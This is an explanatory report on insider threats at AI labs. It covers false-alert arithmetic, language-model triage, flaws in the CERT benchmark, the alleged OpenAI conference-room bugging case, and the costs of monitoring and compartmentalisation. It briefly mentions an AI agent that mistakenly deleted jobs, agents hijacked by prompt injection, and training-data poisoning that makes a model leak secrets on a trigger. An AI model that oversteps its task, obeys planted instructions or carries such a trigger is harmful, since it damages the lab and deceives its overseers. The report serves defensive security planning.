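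To get back to 50 false alerts a year, a lab would need a daily test that wrongly flags no more than one honest person in 25,000. The lab can get closer by raising the threshold for an alert, but the test would then miss more of the thieves who copy a little at a time.

Language-model triage is attractive because there are so many alerts. If an investigator spent a full day on every alert, the lab would need 50 investigators. Suppose a language model dismisses 95% of the false alerts and keeps 90% of the true ones. That would leave about 625 false alerts and 40 true ones, which three investigators could handle. The share of alerts that are true would rise from 0.4% to 6%.

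These rates are invented, and the calculation treats the model's mistakes as independent. If the model accepts a thief's cover story once, it will probably accept it on all ten days. The lab can check for such mistakes by sending investigators a random sample of the alerts the model dismissed, and by having trusted employees stage thefts with prepared excuses. Without tests like these, the lab can't tell whether alerts are falling because the model is dismissing false alarms or because it is missing real thefts.

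Triage saves investigators' time, but the lab still needs investigators. OpenAI reportedly cut staff from its insider-risk team in 2025. A smaller team with better software could examine as many serious cases as before, but the reported cut alone doesn't show whether OpenAI's team can do so.

### What a high benchmark score is worth

Companies rarely publish records of their employees' behaviour, let alone records that identify the malicious ones. Many researchers therefore test their detectors on the CERT dataset, made by a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. It contains about a year and a half of software-generated logs from a fictional company, covering its staff's logins, emails, web visits, file activity and USB use. The designers added a few insiders whose malicious actions they scripted.

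The number of insiders varies greatly between versions. Release 4.2 has 70 among 1,000 employees, and release 6.2 has 5 among 4,000. The same hypothetical test, which catches 90% of thieves and flags 1% of honest people, would give these results:

| Group tested | Honest people flagged | Thieves flagged | Share of flagged who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT release 4.2 | 9 | 63 | 87% |
| CERT release 6.2 | 40 | 4 or 5 | 10% |
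| Hypothetical lab of 5,000 | 50 | 4 or 5 | 8% |

The test looks excellent on release 4.2 only because 7% of the simulated employees are malicious. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, is even less informative. A program that never flagged anyone would correctly judge 93% of employees in release 4.2 and 99.9% in release 6.2. Papers on this dataset often report accuracy above 95%, so a more useful figure to look for is the number of false alerts per employee per day.

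The scripts are also easy for a detector to learn. In one, an employee who has never worked late or used a USB drive starts doing both, uploads data to WikiLeaks and soon leaves the company. In another, an employee browses job websites and copies unusual amounts of data to a USB drive before joining a competitor. A detector that scores well has learned to spot late nights and USB drives among simulated employees with fairly regular habits. At an AI lab, it would flag many researchers for working late, and a careful thief wouldn't use a USB drive.

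The imaginary company dates from around 2010, and its logs don't include modern shared code repositories, computing clusters or AI agents. They would be little help in judging how a detector would have responded to Ding, who pasted material into a note-taking program and uploaded PDFs.

The scripts in this data have been public for years, so detectors built on language models may have been trained on descriptions of them. If researchers also divide the logs carelessly, they may train the detector on some of an insider's days and test it on the others. A convincing test would use people who aren't in the detector's training data, attacks its designers didn't know about, and a realistic share of thieves. It would also run for months in a real research organisation, because only that would show how often a language model wrongly clears or flags actual researchers.

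### The recorder behind the television

A recent case at OpenAI shows what AI tools can add to an investigation and what company monitoring can miss. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen and permanent US resident, joined the company as an engineer in July 2025. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that he had a $385,000 salary and received a $2.2 million equity grant when he joined. Most public information about his alleged actions comes from prosecutors. He has pleaded not guilty and has not yet been tried.

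Prosecutors say that Alfozan repeatedly asked a company "productivity tool" about OpenAI's building addresses, meeting rooms, room capacities and calendars. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, which draws on the Financial Times, identifies the tool as Codex, an OpenAI AI product. It also reports that he kept asking Codex about meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September 2026. Alfozan looked for information about the visit and later tried to find out what had happened, including from internal Slack messages.

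Between 24 and 30 September, someone used the chatbot account of Alfozan's wife to ask how to build, encrypt, hide and remotely operate an audio recorder. Prosecutors say it was Alfozan. Some questions included a MAC address, a hardware identifier, that matched the device OpenAI later found, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*.

Prosecutors allege that on about 28 September, Alfozan plugged a small circuit board with a microphone into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room he had no authority to enter. They say he had wrapped the board in toilet paper, altered it so that it wouldn't exchange data with the television, and encrypted its memory card.

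OpenAI's staff found the listening device on 30 September during a routine security sweep. In a statement quoted in AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, the company said it had used its models "to understand the device and where it had come from" and had identified the employee who planted it. The company didn't explain in the statement which records the models examined or how much of the work human investigators did.

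The conference room had no camera, but cameras elsewhere in the office had filmed Alfozan near it about six times in September. OpenAI then installed one in the room, and on 5 October, according to the FBI, it recorded him coming in and checking behind the television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), drawing on a Justice Department press release, reports that security staff opened a bag he had left in another room that same day and found his wallet, his identification and a second recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him.

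Later filings describe recording on a larger scale. Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) reports that prosecutors found hundreds of audio files on Alfozan's personal computer, including dozens of meetings and conversations at OpenAI from throughout September. He also had AI-generated transcripts and had uploaded some recordings to Dropbox. Antena 3 puts the total at more than 160 hours and attributes it to the device behind the television. If the prosecutors' dates are right, that device can't have made all the recordings, because it was there for only about two days before the sweep. Most must have come from earlier sessions or other devices, and prosecutors also found on his phone a photograph of at least one other hidden recorder.

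OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

### The charge and the defence

Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one count of intercepting oral communications. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The indictment doesn't accuse him of espionage or of stealing trade secrets.

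Prosecutors have nevertheless emphasised his Saudi connections. They say a member of the royal family repeatedly urged him over WhatsApp to come home and join an AI initiative, and that he agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI stock vested. The FBI arrested him three days before he was due to take a one-way flight to Riyadh with his wife and baby son. His wife and son left without him the day after his arrest, on tickets that prosecutors say a Saudi military official bought. His lawyer says the official is the wife's brother-in-law.

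In AP's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, the engineer's lawyers say that the trip was for about two months of paternity leave and that he bought the family's tickets more than two weeks before he allegedly installed the device. They also say that he had lived in the United States for 15 years, was due for a citizenship interview in November and always planned to return. Forlini (2026) quotes his lawyer's first response in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*. His lawyers have since described him as an over-curious tinkerer with no worse intentions, and deny that he has covert ties to the Saudi government.

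In November prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. But at a hearing on 24 November, one of them said investigators had found trade-secret material on his computer. Judge Alex Tse released him on a $1 million bond with a GPS ankle monitor. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports that Tse said the case so far involved "no spy story". The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

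Prosecutors haven't said why they think he wanted the recordings. If the defence is right, OpenAI caught someone who had seriously breached its trust but had no plan to pass anything on. His intent matters less to a lab deciding how to monitor its staff than it does to Alfozan, because anyone who got hold of his computer could have accessed the recordings either way.

### What monitoring contributed

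No published account mentions an automatic alert about Alfozan before the sweep. If his questions to Codex were in the company's logs from the start, either they triggered no alert or nobody acted on the alert in time.

The signs that look damning now would have been much harder to interpret in early September, because employees ask about rooms and calendars all day and anyone might walk past a conference room six times in a month. Alfozan was also OpenAI's only Saudi employee and hosted a round table in San Francisco that the Saudi communications minister attended, so he had a plausible reason to be curious about the ministry's visit. If 2% of the staff at a lab of 5,000 asked an AI tool about a meeting they weren't invited to, the lab would have 100 people to investigate.

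After 30 September the problem was far easier because OpenAI knew where a device had been hidden and roughly when. If each of three unrelated clues, such as being near the room or asking about its calendar, fits one innocent employee in 100, then about 50 people in a company of 5,000 would fit a given clue by chance, but there would be only a 0.5% chance that at least one innocent employee fitted all three. A language model can quickly search years of messages and logs for such combinations. But before the discovery, nobody knew which clues to combine, and with thousands of possible combinations, many innocent people will match at least one that looks suspicious.

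The case therefore supports using AI for tracing more than for prediction. Even the support for tracing is limited, because OpenAI hasn't published how long the identification took or whether the models flagged anyone else first. Much of the evidence against Alfozan came from camera footage and the bag, which didn't require a language model.

Google likewise found Ding's year of uploads only after an investor conference had exposed him. In both cases, the logs became useful once someone had a reason to read them. A lab should therefore keep detailed logs and protect them from tampering, even if its automatic alerts are poor. Physical sweeps are also underrated, because they don't depend on a baseline of each employee's normal behavior and don't put anyone under suspicion when they find nothing.

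Monitoring the company's own systems has gaps that better software won't close. OpenAI couldn't monitor Alfozan's wife's personal chatbot account as it could a company laptop. A microphone in a meeting room can also record what researchers say, including insights nobody has written down, without anyone opening a file.

DiMolfetta and Croxton (2026), in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem*, report that researchers instead concluded that labs need tighter controls on what employees can access. The Codex queries support this conclusion. An assistant that can search everyone's calendars and messages lets an employee gather in minutes what once took days of asking around. If the assistant retrieved only what each person's job required, many suspicious questions would go unanswered, and the lab would have fewer to interpret.

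### One account, several agents

A log records which account opened a file. Until recently, the account's owner or someone who had stolen the password had nearly always opened it. Now an AI agent working for the owner may have opened it with the owner's credentials.

An AI agent can work all night, open thousands of files and run in several copies at once, all of which would look alarming in a person. If the software adds this activity to the employee's baseline, the baseline becomes so wide that the employee could copy a great deal by hand without standing out. Agents also generate more alerts. If 5,000 employees each start ten agent sessions a day and the software wrongly flags 1% of sessions, it will produce 500 false alerts daily from the agents alone.

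When an alert is genuine, investigators have to work out who was responsible. The employee may have ordered the theft, the agent may have misunderstood a harmless request, or an outsider may have planted instructions in a web page or document that the agent read (prompt injection). The file log could look identical in all three cases. Anthropic attributed the deleted jobs described earlier to an agent's mistake, and a dishonest employee would want investigators to reach a similar conclusion.

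A lab can make the cases easier to separate by giving every agent its own identity, linked to the person who started it. The log would then show that Maya's third agent opened the file at 2.14 a.m., and a separate record would hold her instructions and everything the agent read before it acted. For the most sensitive actions, the system can require someone to touch a physical security key, which an agent can't do. These records settle the simplest cases, but they are less conclusive when an employee gives an agent a vague instruction and hopes it will go too far, because a careless employee could give the same instruction.

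Agent logs may reveal a purpose to investigators that a list of opened files would not, because people explain what they want to an agent in full sentences. Employees who know this may use a private account for anything they want to hide, as Alfozan allegedly did. Honest employees may also stop asking the company's tools frank questions.

### Adding personnel and psychological data

Intent is hard to infer from activity alone, so some proposals add information about the person, such as resignations, disputes over pay, poor performance reviews, debts or signs of anger in messages. The CERT dataset includes an invented personality score for every employee.

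Broad traits such as unhappiness at work are weak evidence that someone is a thief. Suppose that 60% of thieves are unhappy at work, compared with 20% of honest staff. In the lab of 5,000, about 1,000 people are unhappy, and three of them are thieves. Investigating everyone who is unhappy would involve 333 honest people for every thief and would miss two of the five thieves. A language model that estimates unhappiness from messages would add errors, such as misreading sarcasm or the blunt English of someone writing in a second language.

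Monitoring can work much better when it focuses on specific events, such as resignations. Suppose 500 people leave the lab each year, including four of the five thieves. If the lab runs the original yearly test only on people who are leaving, it will flag about five honest employees and three or four thieves, so about 42% of those flagged will be guilty instead of 8%. The assumption that four of the five thieves leave is a guess, but both Ding and the Broadcom engineer Peter Kisang Kim took secrets shortly before they resigned.

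Alfozan's file would have shown that he was well paid, had no criminal record and was about to go on ordinary parental leave. A personality test or a credit check might well have found nothing. His contacts with Saudi officials would have stood out more, but hosting a public event with a minister is not evidence of theft, and treating such events as suspicious would most burden employees with ties abroad.

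Collecting such data may lead staff to hide their problems, for fear that the lab will record a complaint to a manager or a visit to a counsellor as a warning sign. The law also limits what an employer can collect and how it can respond to complaints. A blackmailer who obtained the files could learn which employees have debts or troubles at home. A lab can review the recent downloads of everyone who resigns without any of this information. It can announce the rule in advance and apply it to executives and junior engineers alike, so no manager has to decide who seems disloyal.

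## Does monitoring drive researchers away or make them work worse?

Monitored workers are on average slightly more stressed than others, but they perform about equally well. It is much less certain whether monitoring makes people leave, because few studies have measured departures and almost none have included AI researchers. Most of the evidence comes from call centres, offices and university laboratories. In these settings, electronic monitoring means software, cameras or other devices that record what people do, usually to assess their performance rather than to catch thieves.

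### What the two main reviews found

A meta-analysis averages the results of many studies. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) covered 94 samples. The team's detailed figures below come from an earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020), which covered 73 samples and 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022), by a separate team, combined 70 samples. The two teams probably used many of the same studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

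Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link:

| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues (2020 version) | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 (3,467 people) | 0.11 (8,194) |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02, unclear (3,044) | −0.10 (3,258) |
| Performance | 0.05, unclear (6,304) | −0.01, unclear (9,497) |
| Rule-breaking | no figure | 0.09 (2,815) |
| Sense of lost privacy | 0.34 (1,689) | no figure |

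"Unclear" means the margin of error includes zero. The other effects are mostly small. If half of a workforce were monitored and half of all workers counted as stressed, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that 55.5% of monitored workers were stressed, compared with 44.5% of the rest.

Monitoring appears to improve performance in some workplaces and worsen it in others. Ravid and colleagues estimate that the true correlation between monitoring and performance lies between −0.18 and 0.28 in about 80% of settings. *The Invisible Eye* (Bhave, 2014) found that call-centre staff did their tasks better when supervisors used the monitoring data more often. *Effect of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Employees’ Job Performance* (Zhang, Sun and Jin, 2025), a survey of 223 employees in China at two points in time, also found a positive link, partly because monitored employees felt more capable.

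Short experiments may understate the stress that monitoring causes. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress in workplaces but none in laboratory studies. In one of the laboratory experiments, students put wooden pegs in a box for only five minutes, whereas employees may be monitored for years. But the workplace correlation doesn't show that monitoring causes stress, because stressful employers may also be more likely to monitor their staff.

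### A task closer to research

Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, studied monitoring during creative work, which is closer to a researcher's job than answering calls is. In two experiments, with 157 and 117 participants, people came up with themes and attractions for an amusement park over Zoom. Some believed an AI system was watching and evaluating them, and others believed a research assistant was. Partway through, the supposed watcher told everyone that they weren't producing enough ideas.

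The people under AI surveillance performed worse and criticised the surveillance more. In the second experiment they also felt less free to act as they chose. Schlund and Zitek suggest that people expect software to misread unusual behaviour, so they feel they have to behave in ways it will accept. Researchers at a lab that uses behaviour analytics could reasonably have the same worry, given how many false alarms such systems produce.

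But most participants were students working for minutes, and the "AI" was a Zoom account that the experimenters controlled. Schlund and Zitek also compared two kinds of surveillance with each other, not with no surveillance. Their results suggest that a lab should have a person make the judgements that affect an employee, but they don't show how much research a lab loses by keeping logs.

### Why monitored people might break more rules

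Security teams monitor people to prevent rule-breaking, but monitoring and rule-breaking have a positive correlation of 0.09. The simplest explanation is that employers with more misconduct install more monitoring. All but one of the studies behind this figure took place outside the laboratory and relied on workers' reports about themselves or their colleagues.

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) describes a survey of more than 100 American employees, in which the monitored ones were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. To test whether monitoring causes rule-breaking, Thiel and colleagues then gave another 200 employees a series of tasks and an opportunity to cheat, and told half of them that they would be under electronic surveillance. Those who were told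 this cheated more.

Thiel and colleagues argue that people under surveillance start to treat good behaviour as the observer's job, and so pay less attention to their own moral standards. In support of this, monitored participants more often said that the person in charge of the surveillance was responsible for the participants' actions. They also cheated less when the experimenters treated them respectfully and paid them the promised reward.

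This evidence also fits other explanations. If participants answered the question about responsibility after cheating, some may have blamed the observer as an excuse. Resentment could produce the same pattern, because people who take monitoring as a sign of distrust may feel entitled to treat their employer badly in return. Fair treatment should both reduce resentment and restore responsibility, so the fairness result doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test would change responsibility directly, for example by having half of the monitored participants sign for the accuracy of their own work, while monitoring everyone equally and treating them equally fairly.

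Cheating on a small task also has little in common with stealing a model, which could lead to prison. Thiel and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring has deterred specific offences such as theft by restaurant workers. A narrow alarm on transfers of model weights resembles that case, because staff know exactly what it detects and what will happen if they trigger it. Scoring everyone's general behaviour is more like the surveillance in the experiment. The most likely harm at a lab is therefore more small breaches, such as sharing a login or moving work to a personal device. These could still matter, because a thief is harder to spot when many honest people are also evading the rules.

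### What makes monitoring easier to accept

Ravid and colleagues report that workers have better attitudes when monitoring is less invasive and their employer tells them more about it. They rank monitoring of private thoughts and feelings, for instance through personal email or body sensors, as the most invasive kind, followed by tracking a person's location, and then by recording how they do a task. By that ranking, logging access to model weights is far less invasive than using software that scans messages for anger.

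Stating a purpose seems to help too, although the evidence is mixed. In three studies where employers gave no reason for monitoring, the correlation between monitoring and workers' attitudes was −0.27, but the margin of error included zero. In an experiment with 814 people who imagined working in a call centre, Schlund and Zitek found that participants felt freer and were less inclined to resist AI surveillance when its purpose was to help them improve. In Guglielmo's dissertation on full-time remote workers in the United States, monitoring was associated with lower engagement in general, but with higher engagement among people who thought it was meant to support them.

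*An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (Siegel, König and Jörg, 2025), the best test in real workplaces, is less encouraging. It used 391 questionnaires from blue-collar workers at 29 German organisations. More heavily monitored workers were more stressed, and the link was no weaker where they thought the monitoring was meant to help them, where managers consulted their teams, or where the works council was influential (an elected body of employees that, in Germany, can block some new monitoring systems).

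Consultation may still be worthwhile. In a survey that Thiel and colleagues cite, explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance of it by about 70%. But people can accept monitoring and still find it stressful, so a lab shouldn't expect an explanation to remove the stress.

No large study has separately examined monitoring used only for security. Ravid and colleagues group loss prevention with performance appraisal, because both hold individuals to account. They put monitoring that protects people and organisations from harm in a second category, with administrative record-keeping. A lab's insider-threat programme could belong in either. The difference matters because workers' attitudes were worse under the first kind (−0.20) and slightly better under the second (0.05), though the second figure comes from only three samples.

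The strongest reason to expect less harm from security-only monitoring is indirect evidence from Siegel and colleagues. They found that the correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.31 when the system gave workers feedback on their performance, compared with −0.10 when it didn't. The correlation was −0.25 when there were performance targets and −0.08 when there were none. Security logging requires neither feedback nor targets, but if managers can use the logs to see who left early, it becomes performance monitoring. A lab can prevent this by keeping security data away from line managers and barring its use in reviews, pay and promotion.

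### The case for treating people well

Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016), at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, argue that relying too heavily on constraint, monitoring and punishment can make insider threats worse. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, they propose adding measures that make staff want to protect the organisation, such as fair pay, flexible hours, honest communication and supportive managers. These measures are meant to raise perceived organisational support, the extent to which employees believe their employer values their work and cares about their well-being.

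Moore and colleagues first examined three real incidents involving disgruntled insiders. They rated each insider from −2 to 2 on engagement with the job, connection to co-workers and perceived support. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two and connection in one. Two of the insiders stayed on fairly good terms with their colleagues while they betrayed the organisation, so a friendly team isn't much of a safeguard by itself.

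They then surveyed people who handled insider-threat cases, one from each organisation, and received 23 usable responses. On five-point scales, each extra point of perceived support was associated with about one point less misbehaviour, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 2.7 points. Each extra point of fair treatment was associated with about a third of a point less.

This is weak evidence of cause and effect. The respondents belonged to an information-sharing group and were not a random sample, and only 22% of them answered every question. Each was guessing both how their colleagues felt and how often they misbehaved. Someone who likes their employer may give generous answers to both, which would create a correlation even if support had no effect. Incidents may also reduce support, because an organisation that has just caught a thief often tightens its rules. Moore and colleagues say their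 results can't be generalised.

Their report also contains a simulation in which better treatment halves incidents over 20 years, from about six to three in an organisation of roughly 1,000 people. The simulation assumes that only disgruntled employees attack and that 0.2% of them do so each year. These assumptions guarantee that fewer disgruntled employees will mean fewer attacks, so the simulation can illustrate the theory but not test it.

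*Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence*, a later article from the same research programme, concludes more confidently that there is already enough evidence for organisations to adopt these practices. It also describes a follow-up survey in which insider-risk practitioners worried that too much control would reduce productivity, trust and the retention of valued staff. These worries are harder to dismiss because they come from people who run such programmes, but they are still opinions, not counts of departures.

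The recommendation is sensible even on this evidence, because most of the measures are worth having anyway. The article suggests pairing penalties with a confidential way to appeal and requiring investigators to look for evidence both for and against a suspect, neither of which makes theft easier. But better treatment would do little to stop a planted spy, or someone whose relatives a foreign government is threatening. Linwei Ding, who stole documents from Google, seems to have wanted to start his own company, and a more supportive manager might not have changed his mind.

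### The National Security Agency after its leaks

The US National Security Agency is a useful comparison because it employs scarce technical specialists and has suffered enormous leaks. After Edward Snowden's leak in 2013, it introduced the two-person rule described earlier. Anne Neuberger, who was then its chief risk officer, told AI Frontiers that the agency also monitored staff extensively for abnormal behaviour, treating every individual as a possible risk. Independent auditors checked for violations of security rules.

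These measures didn't end the leaks. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools, and the public still doesn't know whether an insider supplied them. The New York Times reported in November 2017 that investigators had given employees lie-detector tests and suspended some of them, that morale had plunged, and that experienced specialists were leaving for better-paid jobs. In January 2018 the Washington Post reported that the agency had lost several hundred hackers, engineers and data scientists since 2015.

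The Post blamed the departures on low pay and an unpopular reorganisation as well as the controls. Private companies were hiring security experts at much higher salaries in the same years, and the leaks had embarrassed staff and ruined some of their work. Without departure rates for comparable teams under lighter controls, nobody can say how many people left because of the monitoring. The hunt for a suspect may have hurt morale more than the permanent rules did. A lab could plan its investigations in advance so that it doesn't put a whole department under suspicion after a leak.

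AI labs pay far better than the NSA, which makes their staff less likely to leave, but staff can also do nearly the same work at a rival, which makes leaving more likely. An NSA hacker who resigns can't legally use the agency's tools at a new job.

### From stress to resignation

Neither the 2020 version of Ravid and colleagues' review nor Siegel and colleagues' review gives a figure for intention to leave, so any estimate has to combine separate findings. *The Association Between Job Stress and Intention to Leave in Healthcare Institutions* combined 38 studies of healthcare workers and found a correlation of 0.44 between stress and intention to leave. If monitoring affects departures only through stress, and AI researchers react to stress as healthcare workers do, the correlation between monitoring and intention to leave is about 0.05 (the 0.11 correlation between monitoring and stress,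 multiplied by 0.44).

Suppose half of a workforce is monitored, 10% of all staff leave each year, and people act on their intentions. A correlation of 0.05 would then mean that 11.5% of the monitored staff leave each year, compared with 8.5% of the others. This three-point difference is a crude guess. It could be too high because many people who intend to leave never do, or too low because monitoring may also push people out through distrust or irritation.

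Monitoring can also put people off before they join, which wouldn't show up in a lab's resignation figures. According to Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, research by Holt, Lang and Sutton (2017) found that candidates may be less likely to accept a job at a company described as monitoring its staff heavily. The usual justifications for monitoring didn't make the company seem more ethical to them.

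### A resignation can also be a leak

People who leave a lab take their algorithmic insights with them, and these can help a rival even if it receives no files. California, where most American frontier labs are based, makes noncompete agreements unenforceable in nearly all cases, though labs there can still sue over stolen trade secrets.

The lawsuits mostly concern files, because files leave evidence. xAI's suit against an engineer who went to OpenAI and the dispute between Apple and OpenAI, both reported by Mint, center on claims that departing staff took confidential material. The law firm Fenwick's *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector* (Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk) describes a pattern in such cases of alleged theft in the last days of employment, attempts to hide it, and an immediate move to a competitor.

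They advise companies to recover devices, check logs and require a sworn statement from each person who leaves. The statement is the weakest of these, because Ding signed one and then downloaded the stolen files again. They also recommend monitoring valuable employees more closely when they are selling shares or interviewing elsewhere. Checking the downloads of someone who has resigned is reasonable, but to find out who is interviewing, the company has to watch people's private plans. Employees who learn of this have a new reason to leave and to hide their interviews.

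Counihan and colleagues suggest that the hiring lab ask new employees to confirm that they haven't brought anyone else's secrets. This protects the hiring lab from lawsuits, and it discourages theft at other labs by making stolen files harder to use.

### Comparing theft with departures

A lab can compare the two losses with a simple rule. On secrecy grounds alone, a control is worthwhile if

*r* × *L* > *d* × *k*

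where *r* is the reduction in the yearly chance of a theft, *L* is the loss from one theft, *d* is the number of extra people who leave each year because of the control, and *k* is the loss from what each of them knows.

Suppose that losing the weights would cost a lab 100 units. The earlier example of access rules reduced the yearly chance of theft from 9.5% to 1% by cutting the number of people who could open the file alone from 100 to 10. Suppose ten researchers resign over that change. The lab then considers monitoring people closely, which would halve the remaining risk and raise the departure rate of those it monitors by three percentage points:

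| Control | Theft loss avoided per year | Extra departures per year | Worthwhile if each departure costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut direct access from 100 people to 10 | 8.5 units | 10 | 0.85 units |
| Then monitor all 500 researchers closely | 0.5 units | 15 | 0.03 units |
| Or monitor only the 10 with direct access | 0.5 units | 0.3 | 1.7 units |

All the numbers except the rough estimate of three points are invented, but many other numbers would give the same pattern. Once access rules have removed most of the risk, there is less left for monitoring to prevent, while the number of people it annoys still depends on how many it covers. If each departure did enough damage, monitoring everyone would be a mistake. Monitoring only the ten people who can open the weights could be worthwhile even if each departure did fifty times that much damage.

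The comparison covers only the weights, not the documents that describe a lab's methods. Hundreds of people may be able to read those documents, and watching ten of them would not have caught Ding. The comparison also measures very different harms in the same units. A researcher who moves to another American lab strengthens a competitor, while stolen weights could reach a hostile government or a terrorist group. A lab that cares mainly about public safety should therefore set *L* much higher relative to *k* than one that cares mainly about its commercial lead.

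The loss also varies from one departure to the next. The first researcher to join a particular rival may reveal most of what it wants to know, so later hires may add little. But the people with the most job offers find it easiest to leave, so the researchers a lab loses because of its controls could be more valuable than average.

### What is known about AI researchers

Almost none of this evidence comes from people who build AI models. In Siegel and colleagues' review, half of the studies date from 2009 or earlier, and even the field studies are mostly about call centres, where the work is standardised and employees expect monitoring. AI researchers are better paid, more independent and more often in demand elsewhere, so they may be less willing to tolerate monitoring, though believing that the technology is dangerous and needs protecting could make them more willing.

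Predictions that researchers would leave are mostly opinions. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would join a start-up if told to live in rural North Dakota. That is plausible, but it is about relocation, not software that records downloads.

Reports on several public resignations from AI labs in 2026 don't mention security monitoring as a reason. Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations* reports that several people left Google DeepMind over contracts that let the US military use Google's models on classified networks. About 600 employees had signed a petition against such work in April. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that in February Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI over its advertising plans and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a letter about how hard it was to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September,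 wanted stricter checks on staff.

This is only weak evidence that monitoring doesn't matter, because people write open letters about war or the fate of humanity, while someone tired of approval forms just accepts another offer. Intrusive investigations may also cause more resentment than routine logs. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security team asked three safety researchers to unlock their personal phones before the company fired them. This will have affected what their colleagues think the company might ask of them.

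A lab could find out more by introducing new controls to some teams several months before others and comparing the teams. Resignations alone would be a poor measure. With 500 researchers under the new controls and 500 not, a difference between 13% and 10% leaving in a year could easily be chance. Anonymous questions about stress would give an answer sooner, because everyone answers them, whereas few people resign. With 1,000 replies, a correlation as small as 0.11 between the new controls and stress would be clearly distinguishable from chance. An outside organisation should collect the replies, since people who suspect that their employer is monitoring them are unlikely to answer its questions honestly.

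## What does restricting information between teams cost research?

A lab has less to monitor if each researcher knows less. It can divide its research into compartments, each open only to a named list of people, so that a thief in one compartment gets only part of what the lab knows. But this makes it harder for researchers to build on each other's work, and no lab has published a measurement of how much harder.

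Controls on weights do little to protect algorithmic insights, which aren't kept in one large file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that a training recipe may exist as code, a planning document and knowledge in its developers' heads. A thief can copy the code, take the document or get one of the developers talking. RAND's rule of keeping weights on servers and off laptops has no practical equivalent for ideas. Experts at the research team's workshop said that even an insight as important as attention, the mechanism at the core of modern language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

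### How compartments work

A lab first classifies its information by how much harm its disclosure would do, for instance as internal, restricted or highly restricted. It then groups the sensitive insights into compartments and makes an access list for each. Software enforces the lists, so taking someone off a list ends their access to every connected system.

Some information still has to pass between compartments. Usually someone on the access list writes a summary that leaves out the secret and sends it through a channel that logs every transfer. Monitoring software checks for unusual patterns, such as one person collecting material from several compartments.

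Technical separation makes the boundaries between compartments harder to cross, even for administrators. Each compartment can have its own encryption keys, so a key stolen from one doesn't open another. The operating system can also tag a sensitive file, along with every copy and extract, and refuse to save tagged data to a USB drive. But the tags can't track what a researcher tells a friend about a tagged document.

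### What RAND's team studied

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Ten participants attended in person and ten contributed in their own time, and the team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. The participants judged which attacks were feasible for attackers with different levels of skill and how well various defences would work. The team compared the two sets of ratings to find security levels that were too weak or too strong.

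Most participants specialised in some branch of security, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the study is better evidence about how insights leak than about how the defences would affect researchers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes by which an attacker could obtain insights. They took 38 from RAND's earlier work on weights and added six:

- recruiting or questioning former employees
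- drawing out secrets in friendly conversation
- watching or listening from outside the building
- planting cameras or microphones inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later leaks secrets in response to a trigger.

All but the last exploit what people know, say or display. The experts considered human intelligence (recruiting, deceiving or pressuring people) the most serious threat, and worried particularly about employees who reveal things accidentally. They thought even an amateur with a $1,000 budget could use some routes, including exposed passwords and former employees.

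The team then defined five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to match the attackers on RAND's scale for weights. ISL1 is basic security without compartments. ISL3 is the first level meant to stop most insiders. A lab can choose different levels for its weights and insights, and might reasonably protect the weights more strictly.

### A researcher's day at each level

RAND's report illustrates the levels of protection with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a recipe for training models with much less computing power, and she needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the data. At a lab with no protection, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read, and she downloads it to her laptop.

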